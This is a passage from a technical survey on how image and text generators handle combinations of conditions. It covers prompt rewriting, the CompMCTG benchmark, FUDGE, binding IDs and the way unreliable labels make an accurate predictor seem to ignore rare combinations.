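Rewriting helped most on prompts where the picture depends on a result the user didn't state. For the dice, a language model can list 23 numbers that add up to 131, so the image model only has to draw them. Rewriting did not help with spatial reasoning, perhaps because describing a layout in more words doesn't make it easier to draw.

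The gain also depends on what rewrites the prompt. PromptEnhancer, a model built for rewriting prompts, raised the overall score only to 15.1, which is within the variation between the two ordinary runs, so longer prompts alone are evidently not enough.

On simpler prompts, the gain from rewriting varies widely between image models, with no consistent relation to how strong they are. In the GenEval 2 results that people checked, rewriting nearly doubled FLUX.1-dev's whole-prompt rate, from 15.3% to 29.5%, and raised Qwen-Image's from 26.8% to 35.8%. Gemini's rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%, and the much weaker Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's only from 14.0% to 15.8%. FLUX.1-dev's rate per element rose from 67.0% to 80.4%, which under the baseline formula would raise its whole-prompt rate from 10.9% to 27.4%. Better accuracy on single elements would therefore produce most of the gain on whole prompts.

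In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the original prompt was for a green bus and a purple microwave. The longer rewrite describes the bus in three sentences and puts it on the left, then describes the microwave in two and puts it on the right. It adds that the objects don't overlap. The colours are now far apart in the text the encoder receives, and each object has its own part of the picture. This comes close to the condition under which Bradley and colleagues proved that separate scores combine correctly, although here a single network still receives the whole text.

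As with the attention repairs, success with a rewritten prompt shows that the image model could already draw the scene. On GenEval, rewriting the prompts fixed most of the scenes that FLUX.1-dev had got wrong. These successes don't show that the image model can work out the arrangement itself, since the language model supplied it.

Rewriting can also be part of a larger system. Luo and colleagues built one that leaves the image model unchanged and revises everything around it, including how the system interprets a prompt, which tools it uses and what it remembers from earlier attempts. The system scored 0.71 on GenEval 2, compared with 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the best of the other methods tested. It scored higher than Gemini on numbers (0.91 against 0.68) but lower on positions (0.64 against 0.70).

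These scores come from an automatic judge and are not pass rates, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of the pictures were right. The judge estimates the probability that each element is right and takes the geometric mean. A picture with three elements at 100% and a fourth at 1% therefore scores 0.32, although a person would fail it. For Gemini, this method gave about 45%, while people passed 31% of the pictures. The gain is still large enough to suggest a real improvement.

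It is still unclear which part of a rewrite fixes colour binding. The longer prompt puts each object in its own sentence, gives the objects positions, repeats their names and resembles the detailed captions used to train newer models. An experiment could separate these effects by changing one at a time, for instance by putting each object in its own sentence without giving its position.

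## Text generated under several labels at once

Researchers have also tested text models on combinations of labels withheld from training. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, did this with models trained to write reviews under labels such as sentiment, topic and tense. Most of the models in their benchmark, CompMCTG, run on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The difference in scores between seen and withheld combinations is still informative because the researchers controlled the training data.

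### Labels placed in front of the text

The method in CompMCTG that most resembles a header is CTRL. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained the original version on 140 GB of text with a control code, such as "Horror" or "Reviews", in front of each passage. The model predicts each token $x_i$ from the code $c$ and the tokens before it:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

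Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream under "Horror" and a positive customer review under "Reviews". Users can add further codes, such as a star rating. Many of the web documents began with their URL, so users can make up a URL that specifies a site, a subject and a date, much like the metadata that Hubinger and colleagues later proposed.

Keskar and colleagues also mixed codes that had not occurred together. They combined the code for a diet forum with those for translation from English to German, and the code for a politics forum with an opening in French. The sample texts were coherent, but the researchers reported no success rates.

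For CompMCTG, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 in the same way, conditioning it jointly by putting the codes for all the labels in front of each review.

### Three ways to withhold combinations

CompMCTG uses four sets of reviews. The smallest have 8 combinations of labels, and the largest, a set of restaurant reviews, has 40, from two sentiments, two genders of author, five cuisines and two tenses. Zhong and colleagues split each set in three ways:

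- **Hold-Out** withholds a single combination. Each combination takes a turn, and the results are averages over all of them.
- **ACD** withholds half. It counts how often each pair of labels, such as "positive" and "past tense", occurs in each half, and picks splits where these counts differ most.
- **Few-Shot** trains on as few combinations as possible while still including every label. For the restaurant reviews, this means 5 of the 40.

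In the two sets with only two kinds of label, ACD and Few-Shot give the same split.

The choice of which half to withhold matters. On the restaurant reviews, CTRL did almost equally well on seen and withheld combinations when Zhong and colleagues chose the half at random, but it lost 5.65% of its accuracy when they chose it using ACD.

Each model continued 35 short openings under every combination of labels, and classifiers checked the results for each label. The table compares CTRL with Distribution-Lens, a method that combines labels by searching for where their texts overlap.

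| Combinations withheld | CTRL, seen | CTRL, withheld | Distribution-Lens, seen | Distribution-Lens, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78.9% | 75.1% | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Half | 77.8% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 49.5% |
| As many as possible | 77.9% | 65.9% | 87.8% | 51.5% |

CTRL's accuracy on withheld combinations fell gradually as its training covered fewer combinations. The amount of training text also shrank, from 68,250 restaurant reviews to 35,000 and then 8,750. But CTRL's accuracy on seen combinations hardly changed, so the drop on withheld ones was probably due more to the loss of variety than to the loss of text.

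The classifiers are another source of error. The classifier for the author's gender was right on only 71% of real reviews, so even perfect texts would have scored about 71%. These errors lower the scores for both seen and withheld combinations and make the gap between them look smaller.

### What the averages hide

All of these scores are averages over labels. A review with the right sentiment and tense but the wrong grammatical person counts as two-thirds correct, although it fails the request. CompMCTG doesn't report how often every label was right at once, but multiplying the separate rates gives an estimate. These are CTRL's results on withheld combinations in YELP, a set with three two-way labels:

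| Combinations withheld | Sentiment | Person (singular or plural) | Tense | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 89.9% | 69.0% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 54% |
| 4 of 8 | 88.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% | 74.6% | 39% |
| 6 of 8 | 81.9% | 47.5% | 62.7% | 64.1% | 24% |

On seen combinations, the average is about 85% and the product about 62%. Withholding six combinations therefore lowers the average by about 21 points, but perhaps lowers the rate of getting all three labels right by 37. Even if the errors aren't independent, all three labels can't be right more often than the least accurate one, which was right 47.5% of the time.

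Guessing would get the person right half the time, so the person label had no useful effect in the last row. By the standard used for images, this is a collapse, and the training data would lead us to expect it. With only two training combinations that cover every label, all three labels must change together. If every positive review is also singular and in the past tense, a model can fit the data by using the sentiment label and ignoring the other two. Okawa and colleagues' network had the same problem when every small object it trained on was a triangle.

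### Why Distribution-Lens found nothing

Distribution-Lens did much worse than CTRL, even with one combination withheld. At first sight, this contradicts the image results, where composing separate noise estimates removed nearly half of a diffusion model's errors on unseen pairs of digits. But Distribution-Lens combines labels in a different way. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, designed it to work as follows:

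1. An encoder turns every training sentence into a point in a shared space. Training separates labels of the same kind, such as "positive" and "negative", and pulls the centres of different kinds, such as sentiment and topic, together.
2. To write positive sports news, the program starts from points that lie close to both positive and sports sentences.
3. It finds the $K$ nearest positive sentences and the $K$ nearest sports sentences, moves to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and repeats.
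4. It converts the final point into vectors that steer GPT-2.

With equal weights, step 3 is

$$h \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{h}_{\text{positive}} + \bar{h}_{\text{sports}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the current point and each $\bar{h}$ is the average of the $K$ nearest sentences with that label.

The search is local because texts with both properties may lie far from the centre of either group. With $K$ at 200, the method averaged 87.4% over eight combinations of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity. With $K$ at 5,000, which is nearly the same as averaging the two centres, it averaged only 75.5%. The method did particularly well on positive business news, where 87.6% of its texts were positive and 91.7% were about business. A competing method nearly matched it on sentiment, at 87.4%, but only 41.7% of its texts were about business.

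Gu and colleagues trained Distribution-Lens on separate sets of film reviews, news and online comments, each labelled for only one property. Some texts still combine properties, such as business articles that are positive in tone but not labelled as positive. Zhong and colleagues argue that the method's search can only find places where sentences with both properties already exist, so it depends on such texts, which CompMCTG removes.

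In one split, the car reviews were all positive, and the reviews of films, hotels and tablets were all negative. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the encoder's points after training, sentiment and topic overlapped in four places, which matched the four training combinations. Positive sentiment and films had essentially no overlap, so the search had no suitable points to find for positive film reviews.

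The scores fit this explanation. With two kinds of label, a model that can only write combinations from its training data gets at most one label right when asked for a withheld combination, so its average cannot exceed 50%. With one combination withheld, Distribution-Lens averaged 45.7% and 53.9% on the two sets with two kinds of label. People also rated, out of 5, how well texts matched the full combination of labels. Distribution-Lens fell from 4.10 on seen combinations to 2.55 on the withheld one, while CTRL fell only from 3.78 to 3.75. The raters scored only ten texts per condition in each set of reviews, but a drop as large as Distribution-Lens's is unlikely to be chance.

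CompMCTG is therefore good evidence that searching existing texts can't supply a missing combination. It gives little reason to doubt composed conditioning in general, because Composable Diffusion doesn't need an existing picture with both properties.

### Separate predictors for rhyme and metre

FUDGE is much closer to Composable Diffusion. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small predictor to estimate, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one will have a property $a$. By Bayes' rule,

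$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; P(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

Suppose the text so far is "Do you" and the user wants a formal sentence. The language model might give "want" a probability of 0.4 and "prefer" 0.1, while the predictor gives a 0.2 chance of a formal sentence after "want" and 0.9 after "prefer". The products are 0.08 and 0.09, so "prefer" is now slightly more likely. If the user wants several properties, the program multiplies by the probability from each property's predictor. This is the same product that Liu and colleagues started from, and it also assumes that the properties are independent given the text.

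Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on couplets. Given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separately trained predictor for each requirement. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 with all three requirements placed before the text, as in CTRL. GPT-2 generated the training text for both methods, and that text contained essentially no correct couplets.

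FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time, and the jointly conditioned model did so 21% of the time. Unmodified GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, mostly because the checker was strict. FUDGE and the jointly conditioned model scored the same on grammar, though FUDGE's lines were less predictable to another language model.

Composing can thus beat joint conditioning in text too. The couplet is a favourable case because metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence are fairly separate properties; rhyme, for instance, depends mainly on the last word. Yang and Klein don't report how often each requirement was met on its own, so there is no baseline for how often all three would be met together if they were independent.

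In CompMCTG, however, FUDGE's accuracy fell from 59.4% on seen combinations to 42.1% when one was withheld. This is probably because Zhong and colleagues, following an earlier set-up, gave FUDGE a single classifier with one output for each whole combination. If "negative, plural, past tense" was withheld, the output for it had no training examples, and FUDGE could not compose a prediction because it had no separate predictors to multiply.

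### Instructions in plain language

The same design choice affected a study of written commands. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) used a small grammar to produce varied requests such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to write news articles of a given topic and length, or Yelp reviews of a given sentiment and length. They scored a text as correct only if both properties were right.

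| Task | Method | All combinations in training | Withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Command placed before the text | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| News | FUDGE, one classifier for the whole command | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Reviews | Command placed before the text | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Reviews | FUDGE, one classifier for the whole command | 64.0% | 4.6% |

Joint conditioning lost almost no performance. But this was an easier test than CompMCTG, because Zhang and colleagues left length out of the training commands for one topic at a time while keeping articles on that topic at every length. The model therefore had to combine two familiar instructions, but it had already trained on the kind of text they called for.

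Zhang and colleagues also built a version of FUDGE with separate classifiers for each property. It was right on both properties 91.8% of the time for news and 80.5% for reviews when all combinations were in the training data. They didn't test it on withheld combinations, which would have been the fair comparison between composed and joint conditioning.

### Rewarding the right combination

Withholding combinations from training hurt performance more in dialogue. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, trained models to reply with a given emotion and a given type of dialogue act, such as informing or asking a question. They trained on 18 of the 24 combinations and withheld the other six. From the seen to the withheld combinations, CTRL's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 67.3% for emotion and from 43.2% to 33.5% for dialogue act.

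They also tried joining prompts trained separately for each label. The vectors for all 24 combinations nearly collapsed into four groups when plotted, one for each dialogue act, so the emotion label hardly changed the input. Replies still had the right emotion 60.9% of the time, compared with 50.4% for a model without labels, so the emotion label seems to have had some effect.

Their own method, DCG, passes all the labels through one shared layer and adds a loss that contrasts the correct combination $c$ with altered ones $c'$:

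$$L = -\log \frac{P(r \mid d, c)}{P(r \mid d, c) + \sum_{c'} P(r \mid d, c')}$$

Here $d$ is the conversation so far and $r$ is the reply. The loss is small only if the reply is much more probable under its true labels than under the altered ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a similar fix when they gave CLIP scrambled captions as wrong answers. DCG's scores fell by only 0.4 points on emotion and 0.1 on dialogue act when the combination of labels was unseen.

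DCG did not repeat that success on CompMCTG. With one combination withheld, it fell from 79.7% to 76.7%, about as much as CTRL did. With as few training combinations as possible, it fell from 78.9% to 59.3%, which was worse than CTRL.

The six unseen combinations in the dialogue study may be harder than the 18 seen ones regardless of training, which could explain part of the gap. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), Qwen3-8B given plain instructions succeeded on 90.7% of "seen" pairs of behaviours and 71.8% of "unseen" ones, even though the split applied only to the training of a different method. One difficult pair asked for German text in title case, which conflicts with German capitalisation rules. CompMCTG's Hold-Out split avoids this problem because it withholds each combination in turn.

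Zhong and colleagues had a more general way to reward recombination. Their program takes a trial training step on one batch of texts, then measures the loss on a second batch that pairs the same labels differently. It updates the model to reduce both losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta; B_1) + \lambda\, L\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta; B_1);\; B_2\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's trainable parameters, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the two batches, $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second loss. The method improved accuracy on withheld combinations in 94.4% of cases, but by at most 3.6 points. It also needs training data in which labels occur in several pairings, so it can't help in the Few-Shot split, where the problem is worst.

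### Current language models

CompMCTG includes two models that work from examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT. With one combination withheld, LLaMA-2's score fell from 62.6% to 40.8% and ChatGPT's from 56.6% to 49.2%. Neither result is a fair test of combining labels. The prompts used codes such as "cuisine-0" instead of "Asian", so the models had to infer the meaning from five examples. For seen combinations, all five examples had exactly the requested labels. For withheld combinations, the examples were chosen at random from other combinations and might not include every requested code.

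Newer tests give the constraints in plain language. They measure how much the constraints interfere with one another, but they don't withhold combinations from training.

*ReFormBench* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, answered 5,000 instructions with three formatting requirements each, and also answered with each requirement separately. It met all three together 64.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% predicted by multiplying its separate success rates. Combining the requirements therefore reduced success only slightly. The drop was no larger for requirements that went against the model's usual format (2.8 points) than for those that matched it (4.0 points).

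The results on *ComplexIF* seem to point the other way. Each of its 14 models scores above the baseline, by about 3 points on average with two constraints and 6 with three. The two benchmarks probably differ because failures on *ComplexIF* cluster in hard tasks, whereas *ReFormBench* accounts for difficulty by multiplying success rates for the same instruction.

Even mild interference makes models unreliable at following long lists of constraints. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, the strongest of 15 models fell below 50% success at seven constraints, and 12 of the models fell below it at three or fewer. Constraints on the structure of an answer hurt performance about twice as much as constraints on its words. Only improving success on each constraint helped, not choosing or arranging the constraints differently.

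Researchers still try to combine separately trained controls in current models, often by adding a vector for each attribute to the model's internal activations (steering). *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that in all four models tested, adding one vector for a language and another for conciseness generally worked less well than asking for both in the prompt.

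Some joint training seems to help. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* trains a token for each behaviour and another that stands for "and". Placing the behaviour tokens side by side failed on complex combinations. Adding the "and" token gave better results than plain instructions on combinations it had not been trained on, and using the tokens and instructions together worked best. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps the separate vectors fixed and trains only their strengths, with all the vectors active at once so that the strengths are adjusted to one another. Across nine models, this worked better than adding the vectors at a constant strength.

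## How far the image results apply to text predictors

CompMCTG showed that language models lose accuracy on label combinations that were absent from their training data. Its scores don't distinguish between the possible causes, each of which would need a different remedy. The image experiments separate these causes, but only some of them apply to a text predictor with a header.

| Cause | In image models | In a text predictor with a header |
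|---|---|---|
| Labels mixed in encoding | CLIP mixes the colours of two objects | Less likely, because every label stays available at every token |
| Labels encoded but unused | FLUX leaves out objects it can draw | Yes, especially for unusual combinations |
| Wrong combination rule | Added scores give hybrids or empty scenes | Only with composed conditioning |
| Combination absent from training | A network draws small triangles instead of small circles | Yes, especially for authors and dates |
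| Unreliable labels | Captions omit or misstate details | Yes, even if the predictor is perfectly accurate |

### Several objects or a single document

An image prompt can assign colours to several objects, but a header's labels all describe one document, so there is no direct counterpart to giving an object the wrong colour. Feng and Steinhardt note in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that binding becomes a problem when a model has to reason about two or more things of the same kind. The author, date and rating in a header are of different kinds.

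Swapping can return when a document has several speakers. If the header of an interview describes one speaker as a professor and the other as a first-year student, the predictor could write the student's answers with the professor's knowledge. Swapping can also return when two fields take the same kind of value. Given a header for a biography of Darwin by Huxley, the predictor might write a biography of Huxley by Darwin.

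Omission, blending and reversion can all occur in a single document. In reversion, the output returns to a familiar combination, as when Stable Diffusion draws a yellow banana despite a request for a red one. A text predictor asked for an excellent essay by a novice could revert to a typical novice essay, or to an excellent essay that no novice would write.

### Why compression matters less in text

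Stable Diffusion gets its word vectors from a separate, frozen encoder, but a language model produces its own. The same training that teaches it to write also shapes those vectors. Whenever it predicts a token, attention lets it draw on the vectors for every label in the header.

Training a text predictor also rewards the use of labels much more often than CLIP's training did, since CLIP's training only tested each caption as a whole. In a document of 1,000 tokens, the header can improve 1,000 predictions, each with its own term in the loss.

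There are two reasons for caution. After a few paragraphs, the text itself reveals most of what the header says about the author and the quality, so training does little to teach the network to keep using the labels. Early mistakes can also persist. If the first paragraph comes out in the wrong voice, it becomes evidence for the wrong author, and the rest of the document is likely to follow it. Early denoising steps constrain a picture's layout in a similar way.

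Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, argue that a persona given in a prompt fades as the context grows. They had three small models answer survey questions as a person described in a short backstory. The models averaged 27–29% correct, and all three scored 13.8% on politics, which suggests that they gave the same default answers whatever the backstory said. A trained representation of the persona raised the averages to 38–41%. These scores are better evidence that models neglect a persona than that its influence fades as the context grows.

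### How language models mark pairs

Feng and Steinhardt studied how a language model keeps track of which attribute belongs to whom. Most of their experiments used Meta's LLaMA 30B and short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok".

They proposed that the model adds a mark, which they call a binding ID, to its internal vectors for each name and each country. Alice and France get the first mark, while Bob and Thailand get the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose mark matches his. For the countries, the proposal is

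$$z_{\text{France}} = f(\text{France}) + b_1, \qquad z_{\text{Thailand}} = f(\text{Thailand}) + b_2$$

where $f$ represents the country itself and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the marks. The names have a corresponding pair of marks.

Replacing the vectors for "France" with those for the first country in a different text changed the model's answers about Alice to fit the new country, but left its answers about Bob the same. Altering the model's position codes so that the two names traded places hardly changed the answers, so the link between a name and a country doesn't depend on where the words stand.

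In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the marks and changed nothing else. They estimated the difference $b_2 - b_1$ by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the vectors for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand. If the proposal is right, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

| Marks exchanged | Correct about Alice | Correct about Bob |
|---|---|---|
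| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of marks almost always caused misassignment, and swapping both sets restored the correct assignments. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

Marks estimated from texts on one subject also work on another. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the marks with ones estimated from sentences about coloured shapes, and the model still got 71% of the capitals right, compared with 88% using marks from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. A language model therefore seems to use much the same method for red cubes and blue balls as for people and cities. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way.

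The marks seem to record the order in which items are listed. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B lists of the contents of seven boxes, starting for example with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They looked for the directions in which the model's internal vectors for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers, the vectors were arranged along one of these directions in the order the boxes were listed.

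They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction. After one step, the model tended to answer that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. After three steps, it most often named the fourth object on the list. A step sometimes left the answer unchanged or skipped an object.

The direction tracks a box's place in the list, not its distance from the start of the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, which moved every box further along in the text, the values along the direction hardly changed. They also wrote texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes without putting anything in a box, and the order was still clearly present. The direction therefore mainly records "first", "second" and "third", and the model seems to pair objects with boxes partly by matching their ranks.

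### When the marks fail

A system based on rank should have trouble with long lists, where neighbouring marks are harder to tell apart. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that making two marks nearly equal reduced accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found this weakness in lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They transferred internal vectors from one text to another so that different ways of finding the answer would give different results. A group's rank in the list controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but controlled only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the signal spread over neighbouring groups. The models compensated by looking for the group that contains the word in the question and by using a direct pointer to the answer. The pattern held in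 nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The number of pairs a model can handle depends on its size and perhaps on its training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway to chance. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size would raise it by about 77%. In a coarser test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median was 3 pairs for older models and 16 for newer ones.

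Some sentences confuse text predictors even when they involve only two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) used texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here a model has to link "food" to both Alice and Bob, each with a different verb. Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance, and much larger open models often failed too, but most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then recent frontier models, usually handled the combined sentences. For a document with several speakers, it is therefore safer to describe each speaker on a separate line. Rewritten image prompts similarly give each object its own sentences.

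A model can retain the link between two items and still answer wrongly. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one pair. They trained a simple classifier to read the answer from each model's internal state. When a model answered wrongly, the classifier still found the right answer about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight.

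In a version with six pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the model's internal state towards the classifier's answer whenever the model gave a different one. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, but it also made between 3% and 36% of the previously right answers wrong. Shifting FLUX's key vectors to restore missing objects worked on the same principle. Evidently, text models can also encode a condition and then fail to use it. In about two-thirds of the errors, however, the classifier could not find the answer either, so the models may have lost those links.

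### Reversion to familiar people

Single documents are a closer parallel to headers, and the clearest failure in them is reversion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models from 2023 to write statements by a person with a given demographic and opinion. Some of these combinations were unusual, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or its opposite.

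| Topic | Opinion alone | With a demographic where it is common | With a demographic where it is less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Every prompt stated the opinion outright, yet adding "liberal" or "conservative" could lower success by almost 16 points when the opinion was more typical of the other side. In the survey behind the test, 44.5% of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The models had probably trained on plenty of text by people like this, so models can do worse on a combination even when it appears in their training data.

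With more attributes, models also leave some out. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented people with 26 attributes each. When introducing themselves as these people, the models mentioned 38% to 69% of five basic attributes, such as age, country and political ideology. Real people leave such things out too, so this is weak evidence of omission.

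Xiao and colleagues also found that some labels can have much more influence than others. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers to moral questions, though they give no human figure for comparison. Personality labels had far too much influence. In every model that followed them closely, people labelled high and low on a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, and psychologists call a difference of two "huge". Checking only whether each label has some effect would miss this kind of error.

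### Rare pairings and separate predictions

Training coverage should also matter for text, but its effect will vary by label. In the experiments with coloured shapes, networks recombined colours reliably once they had seen each shape in about six colours. A quality label in a large corpus occurs with a huge number of authors, so a predictor has plenty of material for learning what quality means in general. Dates are harder because an author's documents all come from one lifetime, so each author label occurs with only a narrow range of dates.

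To predict text by Darwin dated 1925, a model has to separate Darwin's own habits from those of Victorian scientists in general. It can't learn the difference from Darwin's writings alone, just as an image model can't learn what "small" means from pictures in which every small object is a triangle. Writing by his contemporaries can help, because the habits Darwin shares with them probably belong to the period. How well current models separate the two is unknown, since none of these studies withheld combinations of author and date.

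The wrong combination rule is easier to avoid. A predictor that receives the whole header never multiplies separate distributions, so it needs no divisor. The problem returns if someone combines one prediction for the author with another for the quality. If an author wrote only poor essays, that author's distribution gives good essays zero probability, and so would an exact product. A predictor conditioned on both author and quality can at least use the differences between other people's good and poor essays. In practice, a language model gives every text some small probability, but its estimates may be unreliable for texts so unlike its training data.

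### When an accurate predictor ignores a label

A predictor can seem to ignore a label because the label is often wrong. For example, in a corpus of one million documents, novices might have written 100 good documents and 500,000 poor ones. The author labels are all correct, but 1% of the quality labels are wrong.

Of the 100 good documents, 99 carry the label "high quality". Of the 500,000 poor ones, 5,000 carry it by mistake. The header "novice, high quality" therefore stands above 5,099 documents, and only 99 of them are good:

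$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{novice, labelled high}) = \frac{99}{99 + 5000} \approx 1.9\%$$

Given this header, a perfectly accurate predictor would write a poor document about 98% of the time. It would be combining the two labels correctly, because it has learned that a high rating on a novice's document is usually a mistake. To a user, though, the result would look like omission.

The same labels can work well for other authors. If experts wrote 100,000 good documents and 100,000 poor ones, 99% of the documents labelled "expert, high quality" would be good. A developer who tested the quality label only on experts' documents would find nothing wrong with it.

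Making the labels more accurate helps, but they have to be extremely accurate before the rare combination works:

| Quality labels that are wrong | Good documents under "novice, high quality" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 67% |
| 0.001% | 95% |

A large sample can distinguish this effect from true omission. A predictor that completely ignored the quality label would write good documents at the ordinary rate for novices, 0.02%, or about 2 in 10,000 samples. An accurate predictor would write about 194, because the label multiplies the rate almost a hundredfold even though nearly all the documents are still poor.

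The remedies also differ. More evidence can help a predictor that already uses its labels correctly, but correcting attention or cleaning up internal vectors can't. Adding a second quality label that is also wrong 1% of the time, with independent errors, would raise the share of good documents from 1.9% to about 66%. Applying classifier-free guidance to the quality label at a scale of 2 would in theory have the same effect, because it counts the label's evidence twice. The simplest remedy is to train only on labels that someone has checked, as Hubinger and colleagues recommend for metadata.

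Some reversion to stereotypes may occur because models treat the requested political opinion as an unreliable label. The fall in success from 91.6% to 75.9% is about what this would produce if 22% of the demographic held that opinion. By the same reasoning, success should have risen to about 97% where the opinion was common, but it reached only 92.5%. Unreliable labels can therefore explain the size of the fall but not the small rise, unless unrelated errors limited the scores.

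Image models may have the same problem. If most training pictures captioned with "blue" and "banana" show a yellow banana next to something blue, a model that learned its data perfectly would also draw yellow bananas.

### Arguments for and against the analogy

The case for applying the image results to text depends more on training data than on architecture. The small triangles and the ineffective label for grammatical person in CompMCTG came from very different networks, but both were trained on data in which certain labels always changed together. The argument about support also applies to any kind of output because it follows from probability theory.

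One objection to applying the image results to text predictors is that many image failures come from objects competing for space. Two animals merge when they form in the same place, and six objects crowd one another, but an author and a date don't need separate regions of a page. The available figures fit this objection. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* cites an earlier benchmark in which image models' success rate fell from 83% with one concept to 8% with seven. If each concept had failed independently, the rate with seven would have been 27%. Language models given eight instructions came much closer to the rate that independent failures would predict for them.

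Those instructions mostly concerned separate features of the text, though, such as its format or number of sentences. Author, date and quality all affect the same word choices, so they could interfere with each other, or they could succeed or fail together. The correlation between failures on two instructions averaged only 0.07, but it was about 0.5 for two instructions that both depended on the number of sentences. If header labels behave like that pair, a predictor could exceed the independence baseline without being any better at combining labels.

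The age and size of the models tested are another reason to doubt the analogy, at least as a guide to how often failures happen. Most of the detailed image experiments used Stable Diffusion or tiny networks, and the best image models now rarely swap two colours. Frontier language models likewise handle sentences that smaller ones get wrong. The persona results come from older or fairly small models, so current frontier models may revert to stereotypes less often.

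Unreliable labels are the one problem that better models won't fix. A larger predictor should get better at using rare combinations of conditions, but it should also estimate more accurately how often a novice's high rating is a mistake.
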